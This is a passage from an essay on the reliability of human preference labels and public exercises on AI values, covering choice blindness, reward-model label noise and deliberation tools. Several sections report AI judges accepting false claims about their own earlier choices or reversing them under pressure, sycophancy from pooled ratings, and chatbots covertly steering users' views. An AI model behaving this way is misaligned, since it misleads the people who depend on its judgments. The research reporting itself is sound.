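| Described the answer on the page | 42 | 21.0% |
| Too vague to tell | 71 | 35.5% |

When people gave specific reasons without reporting a swap, they described their original choice more often than the substitute. They may have written from memory without rereading the page, or noticed the mistake but not thought it worth mentioning.

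As in the original experiments, people who missed a swap may still have had good reasons for their first choice. The swap also came after people had chosen, and in ordinary annotation that first choice becomes the label. The 91% therefore measures attention and memory after a choice, not the share of labels that are wrong.

Participants in the same experiment agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, when tossing a coin would give 50%. This result is more relevant to the quality of the labels. Anthropic's own researchers agreed with its annotators about 63% of the time. If two people each pick the more popular answer with probability p, they agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². For 63% agreement, p is about 0.75, so roughly a quarter of the labels would go against the more popular answer. Wu puts the existing noise lower, at 10% to 15%. Either way, some of the disagreement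 may come from people who consistently want different things from a chatbot.

### AI judges under pressure

Companies could replace forgetful annotators with AI judges, so Wu tested fifteen of them on 200 pairs of answers. After each judge had chosen an answer and explained why, Wu calmly told it that it had chosen the other one and asked it to elaborate. The judge could still check its original reply in the conversation. Nine judges accepted the false statement at most 1.5% of the time, while the other six accepted it 4% to 33% of the time.

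Some of the nine models accepted the false statement more often when their earlier reasoning was missing from the conversation. DeepSeek-R1 accepted it 51.7% of the time when its first reply contained only the letter of the chosen answer, up from 1.5% when the reply included its reasoning. Six models still rejected it almost every time.

In another condition, Wu described the judge's choice correctly but said that the other answer was much better and asked the judge to reconsider. The median model changed its choice 91.4% of the time. A company that labels data automatically doesn't normally challenge its judge's choices, so this isn't an error rate for ordinary labelling. The result would matter if the instructions revealed which answer the developer preferred. The models Wu tested, such as GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, are also well behind the best available at the end of 2026.

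### What wrong labels do to a reward model

In the third experiment, Wu swapped the "chosen" and "rejected" labels in a random share of the 160,800 comparisons in HH-RLHF, then trained reward models on the full set. Wu tested the models on 8,552 comparisons with their original labels. Accuracy is how often a model scored the chosen answer higher than the rejected one, and the reward margin is how much higher it scored the chosen answer on average.

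Swapping 16.3% of the labels halved the margin in a model with 86 million parameters, and swapping 32.6% halved it in a model with 2 billion. Accuracy hardly changed. In the smaller model, it fell by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels swapped, 2.5 points with 20% and 4.5 points with 30%. A developer who checked only accuracy would probably not notice that the margin had shrunk.

The Bradley-Terry formula explains most of this. Suppose 75% of people prefer answer A to answer B, and someone swaps a random share of the labels:

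| Labels swapped | Labels favouring A | A's score minus B's |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 75% | 1.10 |
| 10% | 70% | 0.85 |
| 30% | 60% | 0.41 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 |

Answer A scores higher until half the labels are wrong. Accuracy depends only on which answer scores higher, so it barely changes while the margin between the scores shrinks. A smaller margin is a reasonable response to less reliable labels, and a developer could restore it by multiplying every score by the same number. So a halved margin doesn't mean that half of what the model learned is false.

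Swapped labels do the most harm by changing which answer scores higher, because chance can more easily reverse a small gap between scores. With 10% of labels swapped, the smaller model ranked 11% of test pairs differently from the one trained on the original labels, and with 30% swapped, it ranked 20% differently. It also relied more on length, as the correlation between an answer's length and its score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% swapped.

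Wu also tested whether it matters which labels are wrong. Swapping the labels on the 30% of pairs with the largest margins changed 23% of the smaller model's verdicts. Swapping them on the 30% with the smallest margins changed 40%, almost as many as swapping half of all labels at random (44%). This is worrying because annotators probably make most of their errors on close calls, and there is some sign of this in the three-day retest too.

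But the experiment reversed all of those close calls, which is much worse than being unsure about them, since an annotator who tossed a coin would still get about half right. In the retest, 58.6% of slight preferences stayed the same, which is what we would expect if people gave their usual answer about 71% of the time. At that rate, annotators would reverse about 29% of the close calls, not all of them.

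To test what happens when a developer uses such a reward model, Wu had a language model write up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts. Wu took the answer each reward model scored highest and graded it with the model trained on the original labels. The more labels Wu had swapped, the less the chosen answers improved on a random one, and with half the labels swapped there was no improvement. Yet every reward model's own scores for its chosen answers kept rising as the number of answers to choose from grew. A developer who trusted those scores would see steady progress even when the reward model had learned nothing about people's preferences.

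### What averaging can remove

Many engineers would reply that individual annotators don't need to be reliable, because random errors cancel out. If five people each give the right answer 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority will be right 94% of the time. If each is right only 70% of the time, the majority will be right 84% of the time. Many datasets have only one label per pair, but a reward model still averages across similar pairs.

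The best evidence for this reply comes from PRISM. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, trained a small Llama model on the pooled PRISM ratings. Two years after the original study, they invited 530 of the same people back to compare four models without knowing which was which. People picked the pooled model's first reply 28.5% of the time, compared with 22.0% for the same Llama model without this training. They also preferred the pooled model after longer conversations. So the pooled ratings, even with the inconsistent ones for "Hello" included, had enough information to train a model that the raters liked better.

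The training also made the model wordier and more sycophantic, meaning too quick to agree with people and flatter them. People tended to rate longer and more sycophantic replies higher, and much of the pooled model's advantage disappeared when the researchers adjusted for length. Taking a majority vote can strengthen a tendency that annotators share. If a format leads 60% of people to choose the worse answer, a majority of five people will choose it 68% of the time, and a majority of 101 will choose it 98% of the time.

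People's general wishes may be more stable than their individual ratings. When the returning participants saw what they had written in 2023 about how an AI should behave, 92% agreed that it still reflected their preferences, although showing people their own words encourages them to agree. Within a single session, their ratings and rankings of the four models produced the same favourite 68.8% of the time, compared with the 25% expected by chance.

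Annotators can also be very reliable when answers differ clearly in quality, as Ghafouri and colleagues accept. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine people rated 300 AI responses, and the average correlation between two people's ratings was 0.967. Agreement that close is only likely when some responses are much better than others. But a strongly stated preference doesn't always reflect a clear difference in quality. In the three-day retest, people failed to repeat about a quarter of their "much better" judgments.

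### Modelling the errors

Developers can estimate which labels to trust instead of averaging them all equally. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for doing this when several people judge each pair of responses. The method estimates the true preference for every pair, checks how often each annotator agrees with those estimates, and uses the agreement rates to improve the estimates. It repeats these steps until the estimates stabilize.

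The method gives more weight in training to pairs on which reliable annotators agree. On its consensus scale, a unanimous vote scores 1, while a three-to-two split between equally reliable annotators scores only 0.03. Ordinary training on majority votes would treat both votes as equally certain.

*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) gives each comparison its own reliability weight, w. With probability w the label reflects the true preference, and with probability 1 − w it reflects the opposite:

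P(label) = w × P(true preference matches the label) + (1 − w) × P(true preference is the opposite)

At w = 1, training treats the label as fully reliable. At w = ½, both labels are equally likely whatever the true preference is, so the model learns nothing from the label, which is the right result for a tie. But the method only works if most comparisons are reliable, because it treats the minority that doesn't fit as errors. If a screen layout had distorted most of the labels, the method would treat the undistorted ones as errors.

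*When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) makes the chance of a wrong label depend on the content and the two answers, which is more realistic than spreading errors evenly. But it assumes that errors usually come from outside causes, such as distraction or tampering, rather than from the decision itself. That assumption is hard to accept as a general rule, because in some experiments people contradict themselves within a single short survey.

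Ghafouri and colleagues agree that these models are useful, but argue that the models measure different things on one scale. Someone with no opinion and someone torn between two good answers may both choose at random, and the researchers would discard the first person's answers and keep the second's. For a reward model, this distinction may matter less than they suggest, since the two answers should get equal scores in both cases. It matters more when people without an opinion share a habit, such as choosing the longer answer, because a noise model can't separate that habit from a preference.

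### Does removing unstable answers help?

Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering or weighting annotators by consistency would improve a trained model, and nobody had shown that it does. Wu leaves the stability of annotators' preferences over time to future research.

In the closest later test, from July 2026, Huang and colleagues report that models trained with their reliability weights did better than models trained with standard methods. But their method counts annotators as reliable if they agree with the others, not if they give the same answer twice, so someone who has held an unusual view for twenty years would count as unreliable. The result supports giving less weight to contested labels, but it doesn't show that filtering by each person's own consistency works.

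In response to the retest, *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* kept only the 291 comparisons in which people had called one answer much better, out of 673 in which they had preferred one. The trained model predicted 72.8% of these choices, compared with 59.6% for an AI judge without that training. Since the filter also removed weaker preferences from the test, the result can't show that removing them from the training data produced a better model.

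A fair test of filtering for consistency would have annotators repeat some comparisons, then train one model on labels from the more consistent ones and another on an equally large random sample of labels. New judges, including people who are lenient about harm, would compare the two models. Without that test, a developer who filters for consistency might mainly be choosing whose opinions to keep. In PluriHarms, the consistency measure that Ghafouri and colleagues used would have removed mostly lenient annotators.

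## Do public exercises on AI values record views or build them?

Companies pick their own annotators, so some researchers have instead asked the public how AI should behave. The largest attempt was the Moral Machine, a website where people decided whom a self-driving car should kill when its brakes failed. It gathered 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, *The Moral Machine experiment*, 2018).

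### Whom should the car spare?

Visitors saw pictures of two outcomes of the same accident, one where the car swerved and one where it stayed on course, and clicked on the outcome they preferred. The potential victims differed in number, age, sex, fitness, social status and whether they were crossing legally. Awad and colleagues used conjoint analysis, which estimates how much each factor affects choices when several vary at once. A young character's chance of being spared was 49 percentage points higher than an old one's, or roughly 75% against 25%. Visitors also favoured women, the fit and those of high status, though less strongly.

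People who could only click on one of two pictures had no way to say that a car should ignore a person's sex. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, therefore asked 2,352 people in the United States and Britain more directly. Some had to say whether cars should kill men to save women or kill women to save men, while others could also answer that cars should treat both equally. Among those who had to choose, 87.7% saved the women, but when equal treatment was an option, 97.9% chose it.

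Bigman and Gray randomly assigned people to the two versions, so the groups should have held similar views. If so, only about 2% of the first group wanted sex to count at all, and at least 85% saved the women although they would have preferred equal treatment. Random answers would have split evenly, so people probably used a tie-breaker, such as the old rule of "women and children first", because the question gave them no other basis for choosing. A forced choice can show which way people lean without showing whether they want a car to act on that leaning.

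### Was "equal" a fair option?

In their reply to Bigman and Gray (2020), Awad, Dsouza and colleagues objected that the new third option was itself favourably worded. The first two options specified whom the car would kill, while the third was worded only as "treat the lives of children and elderly people equally". An equally accurate wording would be that the car kills children and elderly people indiscriminately.

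In a second study, Bigman and Gray had already tried a more neutral wording, in which the car decides whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Awad and colleagues point out that support for equal treatment was 16 to 27 percentage points lower in that study on half of the questions. The wording may not explain the whole drop, because the second study also recruited different people, from another online panel.

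The reply also drew on unpublished data from the Moral Machine. After judging thirteen accidents, users could move nine sliders to show how much each factor should matter, with the midpoint meaning equal treatment. Among the 585,531 people who moved at least one slider, the most common settings treated men and women equally and favoured the young over the old. People's slider settings clearly contradicted their earlier choices only on social status, where those who had favoured high-status characters in the accidents now mostly asked for equality.

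But each slider started at a position the software had estimated from the user's own choices, so the starting position suggested an answer, as an anchor does. Awad and colleagues found the same pattern when they counted only the sliders people had moved. That partly addresses this concern, but someone who drags a slider away from a suggested position may still stop too soon.

A later paper, *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles* (Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman, 2025), argues that "equally" was too vague. Suppose a car is heading for a woman and can save her only by swerving into a man. A car that always stays on course ignores sex but gives the woman no chance of surviving, whereas one that chooses at random gives both the same chance. Both rules are impartial in the paper's sense, which rules out certain reasons for a decision but doesn't settle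 what the car should do. Paulo and colleagues gave 102 people the same dilemmas with a specific rule as the third option: stay on course, choose at random or alternate between the two kinds of victim. People chose the third option 76% of the time when it was staying on course, 67% when it was random choice and 61% when it was alternation.

| How the question offered equal treatment | Chose it for men and women | Chose it for young and old |
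|---|---|---|
| "Treat equally" | 97.9% | 77.3% |
| Decide without considering personal features | 92.6% | 61.1% |
| Follow a specific impartial rule | 89.5% | 41.2% |

On sex, people chose equal treatment by a wide margin however the researchers described it, so that seems to be a view they already held. Leaving out the option of equal treatment created the apparent preference for cars that save women. On age, the majority changes sides between the second row and the third. The samples differ, and the last one is small, but a regulator couldn't safely quote any of these three figures as the public's opinion on sparing children.

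Bigman and Gray also asked 993 people which of two cars should be allowed on the road, and 89.9% chose the one that ignored personal features over one that considered age, gender and status as well as the number of lives. This was another forced choice, so it doesn't show whether people wanted cars to ignore age in particular. Neither car suited someone who wanted it to spare children but ignore gender and status.

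The formats also measure different things. The Moral Machine estimates how much weight people give to each factor when the factors compete, as they would in an accident. The direct questions measure what people think a rule should say. They are more relevant to writing a rule, as Germany's ethics commission had to do in 2017, when it prohibited distinctions based on personal features such as age. Awad and colleagues note that every accident involved at least two factors, so users who thought cars should ignore age could have based their decisions on something else. But few people would think to do this consistently across thirteen accidents.

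### From votes to principles

Other exercises let people put their views in their own words. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, ran one in 2023 to write a constitution, the list of principles that a model uses to judge answers in Constitutional AI. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, describe how it worked:

1. A survey company recruited 1,002 American adults who matched the population in age, gender, income and region. The team screened out people who were unfamiliar with generative AI.
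2. On Polis, a website for collecting opinions, people voted "agree", "disagree" or "pass/unsure" on short statements about how an AI should behave. The team wrote 21 statements to start things off. After casting 30 votes, people could add their own.
3. People contributed 1,127 statements. The team removed duplicates, nonsense, insults and anything a constitution couldn't achieve, such as "The AI should report illegal activity". This left 275.
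4. Software sorted the voters into two groups with similar voting patterns. The team scored each statement by multiplying the share who agreed in one group by the share who agreed in the other.
5. The team kept the highest-scoring statements until it had 95 distinct ideas, as many as in Anthropic's own constitution. It merged similar ones and rewrote them as instructions for choosing between two answers.

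The multiplication in step 4 favors statements that both groups like. Suppose 95% of the larger group and 50% of the smaller one agree with a statement, while 75% of each group agree with another. One group was nearly twice the size of the other, so a simple count would rank the first statement higher, by about 79% to 75%, but multiplying the two groups' agreement rates ranks the second higher, by 0.56 to 0.48. The cut-off turned out to be 0.723, which corresponds to about 85% agreement in each group.

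*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process is still a kind of majority rule. The scoring method partly answers this objection, but it protects a minority only if the software identifies that minority as a group. Suppose a principle would harm 3% of people, spread evenly across the two groups, and only they object to it. It would score 0.97 × 0.97, or about 0.94, and easily make the list.

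The public's votes affected the finished model. The team trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. About half of the ideas in the two constitutions overlapped, but the public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities. The model trained on it showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test, and the two models performed about equally well in mathematics and language.

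It is less clear whether people wanted this difference, because the team reworded their statements to fit the training method. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful", and nobody voted on the change. Many answers could meet the original standard, but the new version requires the most respectful one, even if a blunter answer would be more useful.

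The model also had to interpret words that voters may have understood differently. Under the public's constitution, answers should be unbiased and objective. The model trained on it declined more often to answer questions about political opinions, and Huang and colleagues suspect that these principles were the reason. Voters who wanted a model that stays out of politics may have voted for the same statement as voters who wanted one that sets out both sides.

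The median agreement score was high, at 0.70 before the selection, which Huang and colleagues take as a sign of common ground. But vague statements would also produce high agreement. The final constitution includes "Choose the response that has the most good qualities", which is hard to oppose and gives a model almost no guidance. The researchers acknowledge that they didn't show people examples of how a model behaves, let them discuss the statements, or ask what should happen when principles conflict. Someone may want an AI to be both honest and kind, but we can't tell from her votes which matters more to her when a user asks whether his poem is good.

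### Checking a company's rules against the public

OpenAI started with an existing rulebook for its models, the Model Spec, and asked people whether they agreed with it. After pilot studies with about 1,000 people, which it mentioned in February 2025, OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people worldwide. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that they largely agreed with the rules and that the company made changes where they didn't. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) puts agreement at 80% and says that participants came from more than 50 countries.

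According to a summary on Longterm Wiki, OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposals, adopted some, deferred others and rejected the rest as unworkable or contrary to its principles. It also released the data, so outsiders can check its interpretation. This is a consultation in which the company keeps the final say, so the public did not write the resulting rules. People who compare their views with an existing rulebook can correct it, but they are less likely to raise something it leaves out. OpenAI says in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that it is still investing in collective alignment.

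### Which value is wiser?

*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) argues that voting on statements collects the wrong thing. It classes some of the statements people approved in Anthropic's exercise as policies, goals or vague aspirations, such as "The AI should be fun", rather than values. Following the philosopher Charles Taylor, it defines a value as something a person looks for when choosing because it matters in itself. When you pick a restaurant for dinner with an old friend, needing one that is open is only a practical requirement, but if you also look for one quiet enough for a close conversation, that reflects something you value.

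They tried to collect such values from 500 Americans, representative in age, sex and political affiliation. Each person picked one of three difficult messages to ChatGPT. In one, a Christian girl who is considering an abortion asks what to do. GPT-4 then interviewed the person about what the chatbot should consider in its reply. If someone answered with a slogan, GPT-4 asked about their own choices or people they admired, and what they had paid attention to. It summarised the result on a "values card", which the person could edit. One card on the abortion question was about helping the girl find people with more life experience who could give her perspective.

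In the second stage, GPT-4 wrote short stories in which a fictional person moves from one value to another. Participants read three stories and said whether the person had become wiser. When a majority said yes, the researchers drew an arrow from the first value to the second. The finished "moral graph" had 85 values and 100 arrows.

The researchers used PageRank, Google's method for ranking web pages, to find the winning values. An arrow counts for more if it comes from a value that other arrows point to. A value can therefore win because people consider it wiser than other well-regarded values, even if few people came up with it. "Informed Autonomy", the value that women with experience of the abortion decision mentioned most often, rose towards the top as more people took part. It slipped slightly when the researchers counted direct votes instead.

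About 89% of participants felt well represented by the process, and the same share thought their value had ended up in a fair place. But people in the choice blindness experiments also endorsed answers they had never given, so approval of a well-written card is weak evidence that it describes a value someone already held. Participants were about as likely to select cards that others had written for a different message (38.3%) as cards for the message they had picked (38.2%). Klingefjord and colleagues take this to mean that the values apply widely, but it could also mean that the cards were agreeable enough for people to approve of them for any message.

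The stories are the weakest part. The researchers instructed GPT-4 to make each move from one value to another look like a plausible gain in wisdom, and they admit that they don't know how far a convincing story can sway people. They report that the graph contains only one small circle, in which each value is judged wiser than the next, and they see this as a sign of coherence. But if GPT-4 usually wrote the story in only one direction, circles would be rare whatever people thought. The researchers could easily have checked this by showing other participants the same change in reverse. If those participants also thought the person in the story had become wiser, the judgment would have come from the way the story was told.

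The format also leaves out some moral views by design, including flat prohibitions, which the graph cannot represent. A participant who begins with "Abortion is murder" will end up with a card about what she pays attention to when making choices. Klingefjord and colleagues regard such statements as slogans with a more personal value underneath. The card may well express something she cares about, but she may also have meant exactly what she said.

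### A statement for the whole group

Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine drafts a statement that people with different opinions can all support. It is named after Jürgen Habermas, the philosopher who proposed that rational people will agree if they can discuss an issue under ideal conditions. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested it with 5,734 people in Britain, mostly in groups of five (*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, 2024).

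Suppose a group is considering whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each member privately writes a paragraph giving an opinion and the reasons for it. One language model drafts many possible group statements, and another predicts how each member would rank them. The system treats these predictions as ballots in a ranked-choice election and shows the group the leading drafts. The members then rank the drafts themselves and write criticisms of the winner. The system uses the criticisms to draft revised statements, and the group votes again.

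To test how well people could do the same job, the researchers made one member of each of 75 groups the mediator and offered a bonus for successful statements. Groups preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. This is a modest lead over amateurs, and it is little evidence of how the machine would compare with professional mediators.

In a better test of whether the statements reflect people's views, 245 participants wrote criticisms and then ranked new statements, some of which the system had written without seeing the criticisms. Participants preferred the statements that took the criticisms into account, even after adjustment for length. The system was therefore responding to something specific to the group, as well as writing agreeable prose.

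The process also changed people's minds. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the gap between the shares on each side, so a group split four to one scores 60 percentage points. After using the system, groups scored about 8 points higher on average. In one set of groups, the share that were unanimous rose from 23% to 39%. Agreement didn't rise this way in a separate experiment where people only read and rated one another's opinions. Seeing what others think was apparently not enough to change minds, but we can't tell from this comparison whether the statements helped people find common ground or simply persuaded them.

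The larger side gained members somewhat more often than the smaller side, in 29% to 32% of discussions compared with 20% to 26%. The statements included dissenters' views, so leaving them out can't explain the difference. On average, 29% of members were in the minority, and the researchers estimated from the text that minority opinions had a weight of 29% in the first statements and 36% in the revised ones.

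The researchers also held an online citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to represent the British population. Small groups discussed the same nine questions separately, and opinion shifted in a consistent direction on five of them. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%. Either discussion brought out considerations that most people find convincing, or the system pushed every group the same way.

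Tessler and colleagues concluded that bias in the AI was not the cause, because groups whose statements leaned towards one side did not shift significantly further in that direction (p = 0.15). This is only partly reassuring, because their measure placed each statement on a line between "agree" and "disagree". A statement could fall in the middle of that line and still give the best argument for one side and the weakest for the other.

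After two-thirds of discussions, people said the final group statement expressed their current view better than the opinion they had written. But after 60% of discussions, people said their view had not changed. For many of them, the machine may just have put an existing view into better words and added qualifications they hadn't had time to write in five minutes. If so, the exercise recorded their view, even though a machine wrote the statement.

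The assembly had no expert witnesses, and the system doesn't check facts, so a group that starts with false beliefs may agree on a false statement. Participants also wrote alone and had no chance to get to know each other. Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* argues that AI should support the human relationships in democratic discussion, but this format mostly removes them. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* adds that the model that predicts people's rankings may be less accurate for those who write in non-standard English, which would make their simulated ballots less faithful than other people's.

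### The case for building on purpose

Someone who thinks that elicitation has to build values would not be troubled by any of this. Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1992) compare survey designers to architects in *Valuing Environmental Resources*. They argue that people can care strongly about something without having a value for it in the units the survey requires.

In an earlier experiment, people judged how serious a death from each of 34 causes was for society, compared with a standard loss. The standard was $1,000,000 for some people and $10,000 for others. Both groups put the causes in nearly the same order and gave nearly the same multipliers, though one standard was 100 times the other. The first group rated a death from alcohol at 0.91 times the standard, or $910,000, and the second rated it at 0.89 times, or $8,900. People seemed to know which deaths they considered worse, but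 had no dollar figure in mind.

An AI company has a similar problem when it needs instructions like "choose the response that is most respectful". Few people have thought about their values in that form, so someone has to translate them. Gregory and colleagues would ask whether the translation is defensible, and they propose a procedure for making it so.

To value the damage from pollution in Lake Michigan, for example, an analyst would meet small groups with different interests, such as environmentalists and local businesses. Experts would supply the facts about the lake, and the groups would list the kinds of harm that matter to them, from dead fish on the beach to lost jobs. They would rate each kind from 0 to 100 and say how much each matters relative to the others. As the groups gave these weights, the analyst would check that they were consistent. Someone who says that A matters twice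 as much as B, and B four times as much as C, should agree that A matters eight times as much as C. Finally, the analyst would vary the weights to see how much the total depended on them.

This takes so much time that Gregory and colleagues expect fewer than 100 people to take part, compared with hundreds or thousands in an ordinary survey. The AI exercises mostly involved more people and spent less time with each. Anthropic's had a large sample but no weights, and the team left future research to test whether other reasonable choices, such as a different cut-off, would have produced a different constitution. The Habermas Machine comes closer to what Gregory and colleagues want in one respect, because people see what the system has produced from their opinions and can object.

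The political scientist James Fishkin developed deliberative polls to combine a representative sample with careful thought. A random sample of people fill in a questionnaire, read balanced briefing material, discuss the issue in small groups and question experts, then answer the same questions again. Texas electricity companies held a series of these polls in the late 1990s, and the share of customers willing to pay more for renewable energy rose from 52% to 84%.

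Such a large change suggests that many of the first answers were not settled views. The second answers may also have depended on the format, because the organisers chose the briefing material and the experts. Tessler and colleagues describe the research on citizens' assemblies, a related format, as mixed. Discussion has sometimes brought opinions together and sometimes driven them apart, and it has led to both better and worse decisions.

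Such results are also difficult to use as a measure of public opinion, because randomly selected participants who represented the public when they arrived have since spent days learning things that most people don't know. Their conclusions may be a better guide to policy for that reason, but they no longer measure what the public thinks. Whether a considered judgment has more claim to be someone's true view is a separate question.

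### When does help become steering?

All of these formats influence people, so influence alone can't be the objection. An interviewer who asks a woman what she would do if honesty and kindness conflicted changes what she is thinking about, and may help her work out what she thinks. The interview becomes steering when the interviewer favours a particular answer, or when an equally competent interviewer would have led her to a different one.

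A chatbot can steer someone's views openly as well as secretly. Suppose it quietly argues against a user's view of an economic policy whenever the topic comes up. Most people would object, because she can't guard against pressure she doesn't know about. But a single conversation in which the chatbot openly tries to persuade her could change her view more, because it can answer her doubts one by one.

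The open conversation isn't necessarily objectionable, since a participant may hear good arguments and change her mind. But telling participants about an AI's role may not be enough to keep its influence small. The people who used the Habermas Machine knew that an algorithm wrote the statements, but we can't tell from that how much the statements swayed them.

An interview about values is also closer to the open conversation than to the covert one, because it keeps a person's attention on one issue. When GPT-4 interviewed people for the moral graph, it was meant to draw out their values rather than persuade them to support a policy. But its stories favored some values over others, and participants read them just before voting.

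The risk is greatest when an organiser presents a view people reached with help as one they already held. Tessler and colleagues asked for people's positions before and after the discussions and published both, so readers can see how much opinions changed. The moral graph contains only the values people had reached by the end of the interview.

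## If answers are built when asked, is there a true view to distort?

Slovic asked in what sense preferences exist at all, if different ways of asking put the same options in a different order. A sceptic could reply that they don't exist, and argue as follows:

1. People give different answers to equivalent questions about the same options.
2. Someone with a real preference would give the same answer to all of them.
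3. So people have no real preference between those options.
4. Nothing can distort a preference that doesn't exist.

If this is right, an annotation format can affect which answers annotators give on such matters, but it can't misrepresent what they prefer.

### Testing the premises

The first premise has good support. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) describes a 1990 experiment in which students valued a coffee mug. Some chose between the mug and various sums of money. Others were given the mug first, then chose between keeping it and selling it for the same sums. Everyone could leave with either the mug or the money, but the median value was $3.12 among students who didn't start with the mug and $7.12 among those who did.

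You could object that selling a mug differs from choosing one. Some such differences matter. Thoma (2026) points out in *The precision fallacy* that a restaurant's decor may change how much you enjoy the meal, in which case it belongs in the description of the option. But if every change of circumstances created a new option, no two questions would be equivalent. As Bernheim and Rangel (2008) explain in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, each option would then exist in only one situation, so a choice made in one situation would tell us almost nothing about any other. We therefore have to count only some circumstances as part of the option, and a few minutes of ownership probably shouldn't count, because it doesn't seem to make the mug any better.

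The second premise is weaker, because people with a real preference can still give inconsistent answers by mistake. Households want to pay less for the same electricity, yet they often fail to pick the cheapest tariff when tariffs are complicated. Infante and colleagues accept this example, but they note that prices give us an objective ranking to check the choices against, and we have no such ranking for a mug.

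A preference can also be real but inexact. A student may be sure only that the mug is worth between $2 and $10 to her. Both $3.12 and $7.12 fit that view, so the two answers show at most that her preference is inexact. A procedure that got her to say $15 would still distort her view.

The last step fails too if people build their answers out of something, because a question can then misrepresent the materials.

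### Basic values

Baruch Fischhoff's 1991 article "Value elicitation: Is there anything in there?" contrasts two positions. The first is that people have articulated values, meaning they already know what they think about nearly anything a researcher might ask, and the researcher only has to ask carefully to find out. The second is that people have only basic values, meaning they hold settled views on a few general matters and have to work out the rest.

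Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and Slovic (2006), in *Constructing Preferences From Labile Values*, take the second position. Nobody can know in advance what they want in every possible situation, so people infer specific preferences from more basic values. To do this they look for cues, which may come from indifferent, helpful or manipulative sources.

Suppose a man who cares about wildlife and low taxes answers a survey on how much he would pay to restore a marsh. If the survey describes the birds at length but doesn't mention that the money would come from a tax, his answer won't reflect his concern about taxes. The survey will have distorted his view, although he had no price in mind beforehand. But even if the survey is fair, his basic values may not determine whether he should say $20 or $60.

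### "Nothing to find"

The psychologist Nick Chater would reject even the basic values, if they are supposed to be hidden inside us. In *The Mind Is Flat*, he argues that talk of beliefs, desires, hopes and fears is "pure fiction", invented so fluently by our brains that we take it for reality. Nautilus' *This Man Says the Mind Has No Depths* quotes him as writing that no therapy, experiment or brain scan can recover a person's true motives, because "there is nothing to find". The people who gave reasons for choosing a face they had rejected would fit his view well.

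Chater's alternative to hidden depths is less sceptical than it sounds. He compares us to judges, who decide each new case by consulting and reinterpreting earlier ones. A judge with forty similar precedents will usually rule the way everyone expects, even though she had no verdict in mind beforehand. Similarly, someone's taste for black coffee can be dependable even if it consists only of past cups and a habit of following precedent. A question could still mislead him by making him overlook most of his precedents. If he has few precedents, or they conflict, Chater's view does support the sceptic.

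The economist Douglas Bernheim also calls "true preferences" a fiction, but on his account people have the feelings behind an answer before they are asked, and form only the overall judgment in response. He writes that at a given moment he may be worried about money, pleased by the taste of a good wine and irritated by a mosquito bite, yet have no overall sense of how well he is doing. He adds these up only when he has to choose or when someone asks, and the weight he gives each can depend on the circumstances.

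### What experience brings out

Simonson, in *Will I Like A "Medium" Pillow*, accepts that people often construct preferences, but he thinks much of the evidence for this shows only that people find it hard to judge a feature in absolute terms and so rely on whatever comparisons are in front of them. A shopper who doesn't know how firm a "medium" pillow is may choose it because it lies between soft and firm. After a week of sleeping on it, she knows whether she likes it. Simonson uses the term "inherent preference" for the stable part of her liking, which the context doesn't determine. Inherent preferences have the most influence when people experience a thing, and people can have them for products nobody has invented yet.

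*The Synthesis of Preference*, a commentary on Simonson's paper, lists another of his complaints, that researchers have often used the methods most likely to produce an effect, at the expense of realism. A reply, *Preference construction and preference stability*, argues that people can construct preferences and still have stable ones, and that Simonson never makes clear what "inherent" means. It adds that context can change the experience itself as well as people's predictions of it, so a pillow with an expensive label might really feel better. Simonson's idea also works best where people get physical feedback, such as a sore neck from a bad pillow, which they don't get from reading a chatbot's evasive answer.

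In *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes*, the economist Charles Plott proposed the discovered preference hypothesis. The hypothesis holds that everyone has coherent preferences, but that biases influence what people do in unfamiliar tasks. With enough incentive and experience, people make considered choices that reflect their stable underlying preferences.

John List's experiments with traders of sports memorabilia, published in the early 2000s, seem to support Plott. List gave people one of two collectibles at random and offered to swap it for the other. If ownership made no difference, about half would have swapped. Inexperienced traders mostly kept what they had, as we would expect from the students with the mugs, while experienced traders swapped nearly half the time. So experience can remove the effect of ownership. But experienced traders may treat both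 items as stock and consider only their resale value. If so, they have learned a good way to trade, and we still don't know which item they would rather keep.

Evidence from other tasks is less favourable to Plott. Sugden (2024), in *Daniel Kahneman and the concept of the true self*, reports that he and his colleagues tested Plott's hypothesis around 2000. People often kept violating the standard theory of rational choice even after repeated practice for real money, sometimes in a market.

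Kahneman objected that Plott's hypothesis used rationality to explain consistent choices and psychology to explain only the inconsistent ones. He compared this to studying vision by explaining illusions and taking accurate sight for granted. People use blur as a sign of distance, which makes them overestimate distances in fog, but the same cue helps them judge distances correctly on a clear day. By the same reasoning, an experienced trader's consistent choices also need an explanation, and we can't assume that the trader has simply discovered a preference they already had.

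### Cleaning up inconsistent choices

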